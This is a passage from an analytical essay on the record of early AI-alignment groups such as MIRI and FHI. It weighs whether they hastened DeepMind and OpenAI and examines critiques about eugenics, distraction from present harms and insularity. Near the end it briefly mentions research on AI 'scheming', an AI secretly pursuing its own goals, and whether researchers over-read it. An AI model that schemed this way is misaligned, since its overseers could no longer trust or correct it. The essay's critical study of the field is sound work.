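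Byrnes has mixed feelings about the publicity but leans towards approving of it, because people whose lives are at risk should normally hear about the danger. That is a good reason to warn the public, but a much weaker defence of introducing the founders of an AI company to a billionaire.

### Whether the race would have come anyway

When Patel asked Legg about DeepMind's effect on the field, Legg answered, "I think we have accelerated capabilities." He thought DeepMind had "maybe" sped things up a bit, for example by taking on bigger projects than most university groups could manage, and by changing some people's minds with AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. But he thought much of this would have happened before long anyway, because researchers about to publish often find that somebody else has had a very similar idea. He also pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet,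 the collection of labelled images on which a neural network won a famous contest in 2012, and which attracted a great deal of investment. Legg has an obvious reason to play down any harm his company did, so his admission that it accelerated AI is more credible than his claim that the effect was small.

The early groups had no visible part in several of the most important steps. Google already had a deep-learning team before it bought DeepMind, and Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. According to the *Book review* on LessWrong, DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve just by getting bigger, and fell behind for a while from about 2019. DeepMind is the company whose help from the Singularity Institute is best documented, but OpenAI produced ChatGPT. If the early groups hastened the arrival of today's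 chatbots, they probably did so mainly through OpenAI, where the evidence of their influence relies more on Altman's word.

Commercial money also soon far exceeded anything the institute had helped to raise. Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind and, by Mallaby's estimate in his interview with Ferriss, spent nearly $10 billion on its research over the next ten years. Companies with that much to spend had good reason to invest in AI regardless of Bostrom's work.

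Without the early alignment organisations, technology companies might have invested in a different kind of AI. A company that wants better search results or translations doesn't need to take the risk of building a general system. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but didn't offer it to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded. This suggests that ordinary commercial interest would have produced similar systems, but more slowly and with less of a race to release them.

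People who agree about who met whom could still disagree about how much Yudkowsky's introduction sped up AI, because the effect depends on how close other companies were behind OpenAI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the introduction brought DeepMind forward by two years, and that without it there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would also have started two years later, because its founders would have had no DeepMind to worry about. If other companies were close behind, each year's delay to OpenAI might have delayed systems like ChatGPT by only three months, so the introduction brought them forward by 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 months on average. If nobody else would have tried, each year's delay to OpenAI would have delayed them by a full year, and the average becomes 12 months.

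### Whether these founders were better than the alternatives

Some people accept that the early groups helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI and think this was good. One commenter had expected AGI to come out of finance, or out of companies such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook that would give little thought to the danger, and considered it clearly better that DeepMind and OpenAI were in the lead.

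Legg's account gives this some support. He told Patel that DeepMind always had a group working on AGI safety, published papers on it for years and made the subject more respectable. This was hard at first, and DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, would take the job only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. Legg's willingness to persist suggests that he cared about more than products.

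The founders soon needed the companies they were supposed to be an alternative to. DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014, and OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Concern about safety may have changed how these companies behaved, but it didn't keep AGI out of the hands of large corporations. It also gave each new group of founders a reason to start another competing company. The founders' caution therefore has to make up for the extra competition as well as any lost time, and nobody has shown that it does.

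### What would settle it

Investors' records could show how much sooner DeepMind got funding because of the introduction to Thiel. The introduction saved Hassabis a few months if he had other serious offers in 2010 or 2011, but years, or perhaps the whole company, if everyone else refused until after the ImageNet result in 2012. For OpenAI, letters and emails from before December 2015 would be more useful than interviews. They could show whether Altman, Musk and Sutskever were planning an AGI laboratory before they read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and whether they would have gone ahead if DeepMind hadn't existed.

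It is harder to find out whether starting AI companies earlier also made capable AI arrive earlier. One approach is to measure how far developers with no ties to the early groups lagged behind OpenAI. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released a language model of about the same size as GPT-3 in August 2021, some 14 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. But AI21 knew by then that such a model would work, so its delay shows how long it took to follow OpenAI, not how long it would have taken without OpenAI's example. Internal plans from Google and other large companies before GPT-3 would be better evidence. The early groups probably brought capable AI forward by months if these companies were already preparing to train models on that scale, but may have brought it forward by years if managers had rejected the idea as a waste of computing power.

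## The view that the aims were wrong from the start

Some critics think nobody should have taken on the work that MIRI and FHI did, so they care little about how well the groups did it. They make three complaints: that the groups' ideas descend from eugenics, that fear of a distant catastrophe drew money and attention away from people AI already harms, and that the groups belonged to a closed community that mostly judged its own claims. The complaints don't depend on one another, and they differ greatly in how much they bear on the organisations' own record.

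### Descent from eugenics

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for seven movements that they think belong together. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The seventh movement is effective altruism.

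According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres based their conclusions on the leading figures' own writings, investigative reports on the projects and their money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They divide eugenics into two waves. In the first, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the second, which began in the 1990s, others hoped that genetic engineering could bring improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the seven movements in this second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves, as he was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society and promoted the word "transhumanism". Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, dates the word to 1957.

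Besides this ancestry, Gebru and Torres think the movements share a belief in a coming paradise and a possible apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, and some very rich backers. They name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin, all of whom gave money to at least one of the early groups, directly or through a foundation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that racism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. This claim is the weakest part of the case, because quotations from prominent people can't show how common an attitude is among everyone else.

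The link to transhumanism is much better supported. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and both he and Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. FHI's first large project was on human enhancement. In "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat" (2021), the political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces how transhumanists went from hoping for limitless growth to being preoccupied with dangers that could end humanity. The science writer Adam Becker covers some of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025) and argues that much of the future they promise is scientifically implausible.

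The link between transhumanism and eugenics is more disputable. Many early eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children, whereas transhumanists generally want individuals to choose for themselves. Gebru and Torres doubt that this difference has kept the early eugenicists' prejudices out of transhumanism.

Even a complete history of the ideas behind alignment wouldn't show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which medical researchers use without sharing his views on eugenics. An idea's history can still suggest which of its assumptions need checking, and the obvious one here is that intelligence is a single quantity that a person or a machine can have more or less of. But the basic worry about alignment needs only the weaker assumption that a system could become better than people at planning and at getting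 its way.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies differently, arguing that Torres confuses shared premises with shared conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths AI could have prevented. They agree that human minds aren't unique and that AI will matter enormously, much as Republicans and Democrats agree that voters should choose their leaders. Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label can help outsiders notice these unspoken premises.

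Torres regards the shared worldview as the key to understanding both camps and the race to build AGI, but accepts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that profit drives Microsoft and Google. So ideology may explain why DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI when few others took it seriously, but it isn't needed to explain why large companies later paid for the work.

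Torres (2025) applies the argument to MIRI in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. According to the article's subtitle, Yudkowsky and Soares are hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety. The charge of hiding is unfair, because MIRI has publicly written that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and its leaders openly recommend that people enhance their own intelligence before building it.

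The argument from origins applies more directly to that recommendation than to anything else in MIRI's record. Wei Dai's earlier version of the idea involved cloning or selecting embryos for exceptional intelligence. Anyone running such a programme has to decide which traits are worth having and who will get them, and eugenicists gave terrible answers to both questions. Supporters can reply that parents would choose freely and that the purpose is to prevent extinction. They would still need to explain how that choice could be free if governments saw cleverer children as humanity's best hope.

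### Bostrom's email

In 2023 Oxford investigated Bostrom over an email that, for many people, confirmed the link with eugenics. He had sent it to the Extropians' list as a student in his early twenties. In it he defended blunt speech and wrote an insulting sentence about black people's intelligence, which he said he liked and thought was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the sentence. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding the email. Bostrom had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive, and he published the email first.

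In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said it didn't represent his views, then or now. But he wrote that he would leave it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, and many readers thought this spoilt the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organisation in that movement, condemned his words.

In April 2024, the month FHI closed, the Guardian published an account of the institute's contested legacy with the phrase "eugenics on steroids" in its headline. Bostrom's 1996 email is strong evidence of what he was willing to write nine years before FHI existed, but weak evidence about the institute's research, which critics can judge directly because most of it is public.

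The closest connection to eugenics in Bostrom's published work is a short passage in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Among the ways humanity might decline, he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that people with less intellectual talent would have more children. He took this eugenicist worry seriously enough to include it, but thought the change would be too slow to matter because genetic engineering would arrive first. To criticise FHI on this basis, someone would have to show that similar assumptions affected which subjects the institute chose, whom it hired or what it concluded.

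### Present harms and future ones

The second complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "Distraction Argument", is that talent, money and attention are limited, so concentrating on an unlikely catastrophe leaves less for harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. This delays justice for those people until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

Gebru and Torres also think that trying to build AGI is itself harmful. They consider a system that is supposed to do everything unsafe by design, because nobody can write an adequate set of tests for it. A hospital, by contrast, can test an infection planner because it knows what the planner is for. Gebru and Torres also argue that the companies train their models on datasets too large for anyone to document properly, and use a great deal of energy. In their view, calling this work "AI safety" lets the companies pose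 as humanity's protectors while selling unsafe products. They prefer well-defined systems with limited uses.

This last charge fits some AI companies better than it fits the early groups, except for the Singularity Institute in the years when it planned to build an AI itself. MIRI now wants governments to stop the companies altogether. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky agree that nobody should be building AGI now, though they disagree about whether anyone ever should.

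Brennan thinks the dispute about priorities is mostly about facts. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone within 30 years has good reason to work on preventing that, even if they don't care about people in the distant future, because most people now alive would be among the victims. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible should work on something else. Brennan adds that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. They do, but their present-day causes are usually things like malaria prevention, so they can still neglect people whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan.

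Whether the early groups took anything from those people is an empirical question. Before about 2015 their budgets were too small for them to have taken much money. Many of their donors gave because they feared extinction, and might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics or kept it. The argument that AI safety displaced other work is stronger for later years and for public money. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy in about 2023. A government can move money from one AI programme to another, so ministries' budgets are a better place to look for displacement than private donors' accounts.

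The effect on attention is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once, but the experiments didn't measure how ministers divide their time or what editors put on the front page.

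Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at major conferences, which is evidence against the claim that safety research crowded out ethics research. Some displacement may still have occurred, because ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one community, but 51% of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection had published work that used the vocabulary of both fields. Some of that overlap may be superficial, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and someone who writes many papers is more likely to match both lists by accident. The connections between the two communities are also fragile, because 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them.

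In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two. They then used the scores to sort every paper with available full text into one of four groups.

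| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Barely deals with it, or not at all | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Acknowledges it but keeps to a separate agenda | 72 | 2.0% |
| Looks for common ground while stating disagreements | 59 | 1.7% |
| Tries to discredit it | 32 | 0.9% |

The two fields therefore quarrel much more in public than in their papers. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to look for common ground. The counts for these small groups are uncertain, since a model that misclassified only 1% of the papers would misplace about 35, more than the whole confrontational group. The large group may also make the fields look more estranged than they are, because a paper about bias in hiring software has no particular reason to mention superintelligence.

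Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that, although one field deals mostly with existing harms and the other with future ones, researchers in both write about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. On these subjects, the two groups duplicate each other's work more than they compete, and each could save time by reading the other's.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to separate AI safety from other work on harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define safety research simply as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which includes work on bias as much as work on corrigibility. They argue that people in the field often talk as if safety meant something narrower. If they are right, the early groups were wrong to treat one kind of harm as the whole subject, but this is a criticism of how the groups presented their work more than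 of the work itself.

### A community that judged its own claims

The third complaint is about how the field produces knowledge. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people concerned about AI safety form and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational habits. They used the idea of an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

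They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one such community, and that its recruiting and its research reinforce each other. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading papers posted there on how to make the models safe. At each step, the student meets people who already share the community's concerns. Members also move into companies, universities and government, where they influence the debate. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, sped up this growth with large grants in 2022, and the community survived the fund's collapse.

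The study describes one community, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave AI ethics and other parallel groups for others to explore. It therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, such as string theory, where researchers also train one another's students and review one another's papers. Much of its material dates from the 2020s, so it is better evidence about the field that grew out of the early groups than about MIRI or FHI in 2010. The critics also have their own circle, since the study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

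More recent reporting supports many of the details. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and that it pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more believable. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion among researchers, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. On LessWrong, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, as *From paperclips to bombs* describes, and some users' votes count for more than others'.

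These arrangements keep out a lot of nonsense, but they also let a group's existing members decide what counts as good work. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, may repeat a mistake made in the 1970s, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language tended to see language in whatever the apes did. People who expect AI to rebel may likewise read rebellion into ambiguous behaviour, especially if their reviewers expect it too.

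Insiders defend avoiding academic journals on practical grounds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewers are also overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has heard safety researchers give a reason that is harder to defend, which is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

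Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to disprove its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Without the same count for ordinary machine-learning papers, nobody can tell whether safety researchers are unusually lax, though a field that warns of irreversible disasters has more reason than most to have its claims checked.

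The usual reply to the charge of insularity is that many people outside the community now share its fears. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to members from many countries and professions, including people who stand to lose money if governments restrict AI. But he counts almost anyone with the relevant worries as a member, so his community is bound to look diverse. Ahmed and colleagues would add that some apparent outsiders learnt the argument from insiders. Geoffrey Hinton is a better example, since he had spent decades on neural networks and said that the progress of AI itself changed his mind. His case shows that a person can reach the conclusion without belonging to the community, though not that the conclusion is right.

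Insiders also agree with each other less than their critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which interviewed 17 AI safety experts, found more dissent from the field's standard views than an outsider might expect. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that safety research shut out outsiders, but adds that the field has responded by taking up governance and the study of whole systems. These changes came too late to improve the early groups' work.

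Of the three complaints, this one is the most relevant to the organisations' record, because they chose how to test and publish their ideas. For years they had little choice about their isolation, since most academics regarded them as cranks. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compares the academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But MIRI itself chose to keep most of its new research private from 2018, when mainstream researchers were becoming more interested.

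This criticism applies much less to CHAI. It presented its work to mainstream computer scientists, and one of its researchers co-wrote a critique of the field. In that paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) complained that safety researchers considered society almost entirely in terms of extinction risk, and that their formal work often assumed perfectly rational agents. They wanted graduate students in AI safety to learn from research on fairness and on robots that work alongside people.
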